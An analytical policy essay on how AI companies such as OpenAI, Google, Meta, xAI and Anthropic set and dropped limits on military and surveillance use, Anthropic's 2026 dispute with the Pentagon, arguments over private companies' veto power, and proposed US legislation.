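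OpenAI gave Army Technology a more specific reason, saying that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That was a good reason to exempt cybersecurity, but OpenAI's later military work went much further. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

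*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records Biddle obtained about that contract and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic was therefore doing the same broad kind of work as its competitors when it refused to drop its last two limits.

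OpenAI now relies on specific limits rather than a general ban. Its agreement for classified networks restricts surveillance and autonomous weapons, though the wording has the gaps described earlier. Axios reported that in the drone contest Google left, OpenAI bid only to turn voice commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

OpenAI also says it rejected the Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer first told Biddle that the signed contract included the clause, then withdrew that confirmation, and the Pentagon later said that none of its active contracts with OpenAI contained the phrase. Neither side had released the correct document when Biddle's report appeared in September. If OpenAI's account is right, it refused a specific demand even after giving up its general ban.

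Meta's terms for its open Llama models banned military use and espionage. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, arguing that American open models should help the country's security and compete with Chinese ones. Much of the US military's work with generative AI at the time appeared to consist of small projects and tests (Fortune, 2024), so Meta was responding more to a possible market than to a large existing one.

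The ban had also done little to prevent unauthorized military use. Days before Meta announced the exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on a Llama model. Meta is not among the eight companies that signed the Pentagon's classified network agreements in May 2026, but its absence does not amount to a refusal of military use, because an agency can still run a Llama model that it has downloaded.

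xAI has shown the least public reluctance about military work. It launched "Grok for Government" in July 2025, when it won its own Pentagon contract, and offered its products to every federal department, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*. In February 2026 Axios described it as the only leading lab bidding in the drone software contest, apart from OpenAI's limited role. Musk, who founded xAI, had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Software for a drone swarm does not necessarily break that pledge, since a person could still choose the targets. By late 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, was supplying Grok to the Pentagon for all lawful uses.

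### Anthropic's shrinking list

Anthropic also removed restrictions one after another, but it kept the last two. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It justified them with examples such as fighting human trafficking and warning of possible military attacks. The exceptions did not cover designing or using weapons, or malicious cyber operations.

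By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, and its broad limit on weapons had narrowed to a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude encourages the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. But Abiri notes that Anthropic confirmed to TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

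This history makes the February refusal look less like a general objection to military work. Anthropic had accepted most of what the Pentagon wanted, and the two limits it kept blocked nothing the Pentagon said it planned to do. Such narrow limits were probably easier to keep, because Anthropic could defend them without turning away most military customers. In late 2026, Anthropic still has both limits, but the Pentagon is no longer a customer for its ordinary models.

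### The facial recognition pauses

Some companies' restrictions on police technology have lasted longer. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days of each other.

| Company | Earlier position | New rule | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offered general-purpose facial recognition | Stopped offering it | Opposition to mass surveillance and racial profiling | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
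| Amazon | Sold its Rekognition software to police | No police use for one year | Time for Congress to pass rules | Extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Said it did not sell the technology to US police | No sales to US police until a national law exists | Need for a law based on human rights | Added a ban on US police use to its Azure OpenAI terms in 2024 |

Amazon and Microsoft said their bans would end when Congress passed a new law or set new rules. When the year Amazon had set passed without either, the company had to explain what it would do next, and it kept the ban. Google set no such condition for its 2018 list of restrictions, so nobody could point to an unmet condition when the company removed the list.

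IBM's record is less clear. Its British contract, worth about £55 million, covered a system for police and immigration officers to match fingerprints and faces against a database. IBM argued that the system could not pick faces out of a crowd on video and was not the general-purpose product it had given up. Both points may be correct, but people who had read the 2020 announcement as a withdrawal from police facial recognition had good reason to be surprised.

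These bans also cost the companies little money. Microsoft gave up only potential sales to police, and facial recognition was a tiny part of all three companies' business. Police could still buy it from specialist companies such as Clearview AI.

### Money, competitors and political access

Lost revenue alone does not explain why some companies gave in and others refused, since Google and Anthropic could both afford to lose the contracts at stake. The cloud contract Google passed up in 2018 would have paid at most about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its revenue of roughly $137 billion. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, also less than 1% of the $14 billion a year it was earning by February 2026.

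The threatened punishment made Anthropic's refusal expensive. The low end of the company's forecast was about $2 billion in lost revenue, or 14% of that $14 billion. Google faced no comparable public threat when it removed its weapons pledge, so its decision is better evidence of what a company does when military work becomes more attractive.

AI companies were interested in military work well before the Pentagon began making threats. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Its contracting rules, which are slower and more rigid than those of private buyers, were among the biggest obstacles. The Pentagon has since made many of its AI purchases through more flexible agreements.

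Competitors add to the pressure because each new agreement makes the next one easier to defend. By the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google could therefore argue that refusing would not keep AI off classified networks, an argument the first company to agree could not make. It could also argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

The evidence on political access is mostly circumstantial. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google removed its pledges about two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, but the timing does not establish a motive. In 2026, Turner warned Google's managers that the company was likely to give in because it had many government contracts and was exposed to Justice Department antitrust cases. The managers replied that the leadership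 would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner's prediction was right, but that does not prove that the contracts and antitrust cases were why Google gave in.

### Investors and corporate form

Investors can also punish a refusal. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Anthropic could do without the money because it had just raised $30 billion from other investors, but a smaller company might not have been able to.

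A stock market listing does not explain the pattern either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was listed when it agreed to the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI and xAI agreed while still private. Alphabet's founders also control about half of its votes through special shares, so they are freer than the leaders of most listed companies to ignore investors who want military revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This legal form protects directors who want to refuse profitable work, but it does not require them to refuse it. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A company can also abandon the form, as xAI had done by May 2024.

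### Staff protest in 2018 and 2026

Staff protest helped to end Google's work on Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. In April 2026 about 600 employees signed a letter against the new classified agreement, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google had roughly twice as many employees as in 2018, so a much smaller share signed. The company went ahead with the agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

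A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from that protest. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry also made workers less willing to take risks. A current DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

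Turner tried to persuade a few people Google could not easily replace. The most important was Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the same 2018 pledge as Musk. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the brief and Google's withdrawal from Maven made some officials reluctant to depend on Google. The protest may therefore have reduced the Pentagon's trust in Google before they reached an agreement.

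Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It proposed a seven-member review body that could delay a contract by up to ten days, and a yearly report to AI staff listing each time managers had overruled that body. Hassabis sent Turner to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment of the proposal. The alternative had no visible effect on the final terms. Turner's account may underestimate Dean's and Hassabis's efforts, because Turner could not see what they argued in private.

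More people left after Google signed the Pentagon deal. A Google director resigned over the new contracts, and *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the decision to leave had become "unavoidable". Dean had left by early August, but no public evidence connects the departure to the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori had stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday.

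*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays BBC interviews with Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned that month. Kirsch said that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI. Liguori said colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation, and that it reviews public sector contracts under its AI principles.

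Resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the employees most likely to object to the next contract. A union would let these employees pressure management while keeping their jobs. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's UK staff began trying to form one in May. It would be the first union at a leading AI lab.

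### Customers and public reputation

OpenAI faced a stronger public reaction than Google did. Its February agreement led to boycotts of ChatGPT, dissent among staff and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Within days the company kept the agreement but added an explicit limit on surveillance using purchased data. This is the best evidence that public pressure can strengthen a restriction, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the change was due to customers, staff or legal critics.

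OpenAI had published some of its wording, so critics could point to specific gaps. Google told its staff little about its agreement, and the DeepMind researcher thought the public might have lost interest by the time Google signed. A company that wants to avoid a boycott therefore has a reason to sign later and publish less.

Anthropic's refusal seems to have attracted consumers at first. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, though the chart measures new downloads, not how many people kept using the app or paid for it. Business customers were more nervous, according to the court record. The company's revenue grew during the spring, but its models were also improving, and no published figure separates the effect of the refusal from that of better products.

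### Two readings of the record

One reading is that companies keep restrictions only while they lose little by doing so. Abiri argues that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". In his example, OpenAI's chief executive called advertising a last resort in 2024, but the company announced personalised ads in January 2026. Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years but dropped it as military demand for AI grew. The facial recognition bans have lasted, but the three companies hardly needed that market. Anthropic's earlier concessions also fit this reading.

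Anthropic's refusal can also be read as evidence that a company can accept large losses to keep a narrow restriction. Hegseth had already threatened to impose the designation and invoke the Defense Production Act when Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew it was risking far more than one contract. There is no public sign that it gave in during the March emails or the April talks about Mythos. Abiri doubts voluntary principles but judges that no major AI company has resisted a government more forcefully than Anthropic has.

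The first reading describes the industry better, while the second describes what Anthropic did in February. Whether Anthropic is a real exception depends partly on what its leaders expected. If they thought the courts would protect the company and customers would admire it, they may have believed it could afford to refuse. Internal forecasts from before 26 February would help settle this. Evidence that Anthropic had kept private a refusal that lost it a lot of money would also help, because such a refusal would earn no public credit. Its rejection of law enforcement contractors in 2025 was closer to that, but probably involved much less money.

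Anthropic's February refusal would look less like the choice of one unusual company if Google or OpenAI, after seeing what happened to Anthropic, gave up a large contract over a similar limit.

Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if it dropped its surveillance ban than if it dropped its weapons ban. It bases the weapons ban mainly on Claude's unreliability, so it could honestly lift the ban once its models improve. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from giving in unless the company had already published the error rates and test conditions it would require. Its stated reason for the surveillance ban is that the law has not caught up with AI. If it drops that ban while agencies can still buy Americans' data in bulk without a warrant, the reason will still apply, and giving in will be the more likely explanation.

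## Whether private companies should hold this power

An AI company has a strong claim to turn down military work and a reasonable claim to set limits before it sells. It has almost no claim to step in once an operation has begun. People arguing about Anthropic's two restrictions often fail to separate these claims, so one side defends a company's freedom to refuse a sale while the other objects to a company overruling soldiers in combat.

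Whether a company should set limits for a military depends more on whom the company answers to and what else might restrain the government than on how well it keeps its promises. A company could keep a harmful restriction for decades or drop a good one within a year.

### The case for a company backstop

AI develops faster than the law, and a company can act in the meantime. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thought it would probably be constitutional for the government to record all conversations in public. Sorting through so many recordings used to be very difficult, but AI could transcribe them all and work out how loyal most citizens are. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he added that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to enormous power in the several years Congress can take to act.

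This argument holds only if legislators would forbid the practice given time to consider it, and if the company would then defer to their decision. The first condition is doubtful for purchased data, because Congress has known about the purchases for years. If Congress expressly allowed the Pentagon to profile Americans with AI, Anthropic could no longer object that the law had not caught up with AI. It would have to rely on Amodei's claim, in his statement of 26 February, that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values", and a company is not obviously a better judge of that than Congress.

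Anthropic has a better claim to technical knowledge. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon in a 15 January email that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. In a CBS interview that Pirate Wires quotes, he said that for now "we are the ones who see this technology on the front line."

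A developer's knowledge of its model's limits justifies a warning more clearly than a ban. An engineer who built a bridge should tell an army how much weight it can carry, but a commander under fire may still decide to drive a tank across. The commander has to compare the risk of a collapse with the risk of staying put, and the engineer knows only about the collapse. Anthropic's best answer is that a failure could also harm civilians, who have not agreed to the risk. Amodei wrote that the company would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangered troops or civilians. This argument gives less support to the surveillance ban, because the main worry there is that Claude would do the job well.

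Amodei's most far-reaching argument is that AI could weaken a human check on repression. Repressive governments have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, and some of those people refuse orders or disclose them. A government with drones and an AI that reads everyone's messages would need far fewer of them. Amodei fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Until that oversight exists, the company that supplies the AI may be one of the few parties left that can refuse.

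The more people a government needs to run an illegal surveillance programme, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose the programme needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and ten people are enough, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the programme also depends on a single supplier that has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance falls to about 72%. These numbers are only rough, because real people influence one another and one refusal rarely ends a programme. But the calculation suggests that a supplier could restore only a small part of the protection that a large workforce once gave.

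A company is also an imperfect substitute for a soldier. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage Abiri quotes, likens Claude's refusals to those of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. But the soldier can see the protesters, while Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, whereas the two restrictions matter mainly for uses that are lawful. And each soldier in a large force decides individually whether to refuse, while a company's decision may depend on the conscience of its chief executive alone.

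Some of Anthropic's defenders argue that it has a right to set limits on military use, whether or not those limits are wise. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander bases this right on freedom of contract and freedom of conscience. He thinks citizens must obey the law but owe the military no further help that violates their conscience, so a company may decline work that no law compels it to do. If the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act, officials would have to look authoritarian and suffer the bad publicity, and Alexander thinks this is how the system is meant to work. The free speech group FIRE, the Cato Institute and three other organisations made a related argument in a court filing, *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026). They wrote that Claude's safeguards express its makers' values, so the demand to remove them asked Anthropic to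 sacrifice its freedom of expression.

A company's right to refuse a sale is the most secure argument for refusing, because the right holds even if the company is wrong. It is also the most limited argument, since a company can have this right without making anyone safer by using it.

Finally, power may be safer when several independent bodies can refuse to cooperate. Amodei wrote in June that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. Soldiers can check a government because it needs many of them at once, so each refusal deprives it of someone it needs. But a government needs only one supplier, and if the first refuses, it can use another. Adding bodies that can refuse therefore makes a government safer only if it needs all of them to agree, as it would if a court, a legislature and a supplier each had to consent.

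### The case against, and the best replies

In a democracy, elected officials decide when and how the country uses force. One charge against Anthropic is that a private company "has no business" telling an elected government what it can do with military technology, as the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who disputes the charge, puts it. Hegseth made the charge when he announced the supply chain designation, writing that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces.

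In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a company cannot sell to the military, market itself as indispensable to the future, and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026) that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, the government cannot tolerate an unelected executive having a veto over how the military uses it. He concluded that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Thompson said that someone who openly preferred Amodei's judgment to that of whoever wins an election was at least honest about giving up on democratic government.

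The nuclear comparison puts Amodei in an awkward position. He wrote in June that AI would reshape strategy "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and no democracy would let a private company decide when to use the country's nuclear weapons. But much of Thompson's argument predicts what a government will tolerate, which is different from what it is entitled to do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this distinction in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He thinks the military can reasonably refuse to give a contractor a kill switch over critical systems, but that it went too far when it threatened to destroy a company for refusing to sell on its terms.

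The best reply to the democratic objection is that the demand came from the executive alone. A post on the blog Birchtree points out that the Pentagon was not invoking a law in which elected representatives had limited autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. The post understates the role of Congress, which wrote the surveillance and procurement laws that govern the Pentagon. But the "any lawful use" rule came from a memorandum by Hegseth, who is also unelected, though he answers to an elected president. If Congress had debated and passed the same rule, Anthropic's refusal would be much harder to defend on democratic grounds.

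A supplier that can withhold a vital tool also has power, and voters can't remove its chief executive. Amodei accepts much of this argument. His January essay ranks AI companies as the fourth most worrying group that might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He wants outsiders to watch the companies closely. Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission, but the public does not choose the trust's members.

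In the companies' defence, a power to refuse is narrower than a power to act. Anthropic could deny the Pentagon a tool, but it could not order a strike or search anyone's records. If a company refuses before the military has adopted its tool, the military keeps the abilities it already had. This defence weakens as soldiers come to rely on the tool, because a unit that has given up its old methods cannot quickly return to them.

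Another objection is that each company's limits reflect its own opinions. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called Claude's constitution an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". Abiri, who is far more sympathetic to Anthropic, also doubts its authority to write such a document. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped only about 50% with the company's own. This shows that thoughtful people at one company can reach different conclusions from the public, but the experiment dealt with a chatbot's general behaviour, so it doesn't show that the public would reject the two restrictions.

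Another supplier could set limits that people who like Anthropic's would hate. A company that hoped to do business in China might forbid the Pentagon to use its model to help defend Taiwan. The usual reply is that the government can buy from someone else, and that a variety of suppliers with different values is healthier than a single official view. That is convincing only when the military has several good suppliers.

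Armed forces also need to know that their tools will work. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said on a podcast that he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for autonomous weapons and "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle". Thayer argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology poses a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Anthropic could answer that a written limit is more predictable than most things about a language model. Rosen notes that Hegseth accepted "the risks of imperfect alignment" in his January strategy in order to move quickly, so the Pentagon was willing to tolerate some uncertainty about how its models behave. But testers can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, while the outcome of a dispute over whether a project counts as "mass" surveillance depends on the company. Clear wording would answer most of this objection, but Anthropic's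 wording was not always clear.

The last objection is that the principles are advertising. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic leaked the talks to help with "recruiting OpenAI's researchers" and "winning the consumer who's anti-Trump". A selfish motive would not make the limits wrong, and a company that has built its reputation on a promise has a good reason to keep it. The greater danger is that a company will choose the limits its customers like over those that prevent the most harm. Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. A company might draw the line there to appeal to American customers, or because it based its idea of privacy on the US Constitution.

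### Refusing, setting terms and intervening

Most of these objections are much stronger against a company that interferes in a military operation than against one that never sells to the military.

| Objection | Refusing to sell | Setting terms in advance | Intervening in an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials should decide on force | Weak, if they can buy elsewhere | Moderate, since they can reject the terms | Strong |
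| The supplier holds unaccountable power | Strong only if nobody else can supply the tool | Grows as the military comes to depend on the tool | Strong |
| Limits reflect one company's opinions | Weak, if suppliers differ | Moderate, since officials can read the terms first | Strong, since opinions can change in a crisis |
| Forces need certainty | Weak, since they never relied on the tool | Depends on how clear the wording is | Strong |
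| Principles may be advertising | Applies if the refusal is public | Applies if the terms are public | Weak, since operations are usually secret |

Terms set in advance, like Anthropic's two restrictions, are the hardest case to judge. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that Anthropic wanted to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Alexander replies that the Pentagon agreed to the usage policy in the original contract and then tried to change it. He thinks a military can reasonably want to avoid such restrictions, but that it should then avoid signing contracts that contain them.

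Alexander has the better argument about the signing, because the Pentagon was free to reject the terms in 2025. Thayer is more convincing about what came later, since by early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude and could no longer escape the terms easily. A supplier can reduce this problem by making it easy to leave, and one that helps its customer switch uses much less power than one that threatens to cut it off. On 26 February, Amodei offered to keep Claude available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the Pentagon needed it. He repeated the offer on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), at "nominal cost" and with support from the company's engineers.

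### Did Anthropic want an approval role?

The Pentagon's most serious accusation was that Anthropic wanted to intervene in operations. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael listed the "approval role" among the reasons the company's risk had increased, but he did not explain what the accusation was based on.

A defence official told reporters that Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile if someone launched one at the United States. According to the official, whose account The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published on 27 February, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company. In his sworn declaration of 24 March, Michael instead cited the 4 December meeting and said that Anthropic would require a real-time call before any exception.

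The two accounts differ on the date. The official placed the missile conversation in January, more than a month after the meeting Michael described. There may have been two conversations, or one of the men may have misremembered the date. The official was also paraphrasing Amodei's answer, and the exact words matter in a dispute about who approves what.

Amodei denied wanting any such role. He wrote on 26 February that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". On 5 March he added that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas".

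The court record mostly supports Amodei. Judge Lin did not reject Michael's account of the December meeting, but she called what he recalled an offer to allow exceptions. She found no other sign that Anthropic wanted a say in operations beyond its usage policy.

Both men could be describing the same offer. Anthropic saw an exception by telephone as a way to make a strict rule more flexible, but an officer with minutes to stop a missile would have had to ask a company for permission. A ban with no exceptions would have left the Pentagon with fewer options, but it would also have kept Anthropic out of the decision. By trying to accommodate the Pentagon, the company moved from setting terms in advance towards intervening in operations, where its claim to authority is weakest.

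A better contract could have avoided this. It could have settled missile defence in advance and let a senior commander set aside a restriction in an unforeseen emergency, then explain the decision to Anthropic or a congressional committee afterwards. The company could then have objected or left without holding up an operation.

### Designing for replaceable models

Governments can also deal with a supplier's power by making sure they never depend on it. Wei and Shu propose that a state keep what they call decision sovereignty, which means control over six parts of any decision that AI supports:

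- which outputs may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models and reviewers
- which version of a model it runs
- when the system refuses a task or passes it to someone senior
- what records it keeps
- who gives final approval.

In Wei and Shu's design, the supplier's model only analyses information. State-owned software sits between the model and any decision. It converts the answers of different models into a common format, applies the state's own rules and sends the result to a person. Because the rest of the system doesn't depend on one model's quirks, the military can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. They suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

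This is a good answer to the worry about unaccountable suppliers, and it doesn't require the government to punish anyone. A department that passed the test could let Anthropic keep its restrictions and use another model for the forbidden work. The state still could not control every refusal, because a model's training determines some of them, but it could switch to a model that refuses less. Keeping several models ready also costs money, and the common format might lose some of the best model's advantages.

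The design would make companies a weaker check on government, because a supplier's refusal matters less when the supplier is easy to replace. But Wei and Shu also specify that a model's output must never directly trigger an attack, and that a person with the right authority must approve it. A government that adopted the whole design would impose on itself much of what Anthropic's weapons ban was meant to secure, but it could just as easily adopt the replaceable models without the human approval.

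### Where the two sides agree

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree less about principles than their language suggests. Both accept that the military makes operational decisions. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon is entitled to choose contractors who share its vision, and Thayer, on the other side, accepts that a company may turn the government down. Thayer also agrees with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". The threat to use the Defense Production Act was harder to reconcile with these principles, because using the Act would have denied Anthropic the right to refuse.

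Amodei and Michael are also fairly close on autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The Pentagon did not accept the offer. Michael wants a partner for autonomous systems because "someday it'll be real". They mainly disagree about when the technology will be ready and who gets to decide that it is.

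Surveillance divides them more deeply, because Amodei would object to it however well Claude performed. In January he called domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate" but treated autonomous weapons as a harder case with legitimate uses.

Many people on both sides of the argument about company power want legislation. Amodei supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. By June he was also calling for an end to bulk purchases of Americans' data and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Thompson sees legislation as the alternative to letting a private executive make such decisions. Abiri wants legislatures and treaties to decide how militaries use AI, so that the decision does not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

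The Pentagon says publicly that existing law and policy already rule out what Anthropic fears. It therefore disagrees with Amodei partly about whether Congress needs to act, and partly about whose judgment should apply until it does. Amodei wants the supplier's limits to hold, while the Pentagon wants to rely on its own reading of the law.

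## What legal backing would add

A law that forbade the Pentagon to use AI for mass domestic surveillance would fix the greatest weakness of Anthropic's ban, because it would still apply after the Pentagon changed suppliers. Senators proposed several such laws in 2026, but Congress had not enacted any by 8 December. Even a law might not be enough on its own. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for more than nine years under a statute that an appeals court eventually ruled had never allowed it.

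### Three kinds of legal backing

Congress could support a company's limits in three ways:

- a rule on the user, which forbids an agency to do something whichever model it buys
- protection for the supplier, which stops the government from punishing a company that refuses
- a duty to keep records, which makes an agency log its use of AI and show the logs to auditors or Congress.

| Weakness of a company's limit | Rule on the user | Protection for the supplier | Duty to keep records |
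|---|---|---|---|
| The wording may miss the use | Helps only if Congress chooses better words | No help | Reveals what the wording missed |
| The company cannot detect a breach | No help | No help | Lets auditors detect it |
| The government can switch suppliers | Solves this | No help | Still applies after a switch |
| The government can retaliate | Gives it less reason to | Solves most of this | Little help |
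| The company can drop the limit | Solves this | Makes the limit cheaper to keep | No help |

If the law had restricted the Pentagon's own use of AI, the Pentagon would have gained nothing by replacing Claude with Grok, because the same rule would have applied to both. Legal protection for suppliers would have spared Anthropic the designation, but the Pentagon would still have moved its work elsewhere. With good records, auditors could have checked whether anyone had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, which Anthropic had no way to find out.

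### Surveillance and purchased data

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026, 18 days after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, according to a release from her office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026).

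The surveillance ban may be weaker than it sounds. Responsible Statecraft describes it as a ban on spying on "individuals or groups in the United States" without a legal reason, and the office's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), presents it as reinforcing existing rights. But existing law does not stop the Pentagon from buying location data in bulk. Unless the bill requires grounds for suspecting each person, government lawyers could argue that a lawful purchase for intelligence work is a sufficient legal reason.

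U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a much more detailed bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. It lists what the Pentagon may not do with AI to a "United States person" inside the country, and does not use the word "mass". Analysts could not use AI to match someone's identity across datasets, map their routines or contacts, give them a risk score or keep a dossier on them. The bill would cover an analyst who profiled a single journalist, but Anthropic's ban probably would not.

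Gillibrand's bill makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for people who consent, and for a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people or property. An agency with a tip about a particular spy could therefore use AI to look for that person's phone near a naval base, but it probably could not profile every visitor to the base in the hope of finding a spy.

The bill also forbids the Pentagon to analyse commercial data with AI for the "primary purpose of circumventing" other legal protections. That clause would be hard to enforce, because the Pentagon could always cite another purpose, and few such protections apply to purchased data anyway. The bill's list of forbidden uses is more helpful, since it applies wherever the data came from. But the Pentagon could still buy the data, and civilian agencies such as the FBI, which the bill doesn't cover, could still analyse it.

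An older proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many of the records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, over the Biden administration's objections, but the Senate never voted on it. This kind of law would cover the FBI and the immigration authorities, whether or not they used AI.

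| Proposal | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | No spying on people in the US without a legal reason | Human judgment and supervision for lethal force | AI may not launch or detonate them |
| Gillibrand, June | No profiling or tracking of U.S. persons, with exceptions | Banned, apart from listed types and any that Congress approves | AI may not launch them or select targets |
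| Coons and Reed, June | No mass surveillance of persons inside the US | Human oversight and manual override until systems are reliable | AI may not decide to launch |
| Senate committee's defence bill, June | Less specific than the other Democratic proposals | Puts the Pentagon's review into law and adds design rules | AI may not decide to launch |

Small differences in wording determine whom these bills protect. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes the bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed as covering "persons inside the United States". That would include an Indian student in Texas, whom Gillibrand's bill leaves out because "United States person" mainly means citizens and permanent residents. But Coons and Reed kept the vague word "mass".

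### Human control of weapons

Slotkin's bill would allow lethal autonomous weapons only with "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". This is close to the standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which does not define "appropriate". Putting the phrase into a statute would stop the Pentagon from deleting it, but officials would still decide what it meant.

The Coons-Reed bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Anthropic also cited reliability as a reason for its own weapons ban. If the Pentagon set the bill's threshold, it could decide when the requirement ended.

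Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons, with listed exceptions. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships could fire at incoming missiles and other objects, which would settle the missile defence question, a major point of dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Congress would have to approve any other autonomous weapon through a resolution naming it, and the approval would expire after three years. A fast-track procedure would limit Senate debate to ten hours, but a commander who met an unexpected threat would still be unlikely to get permission in time.

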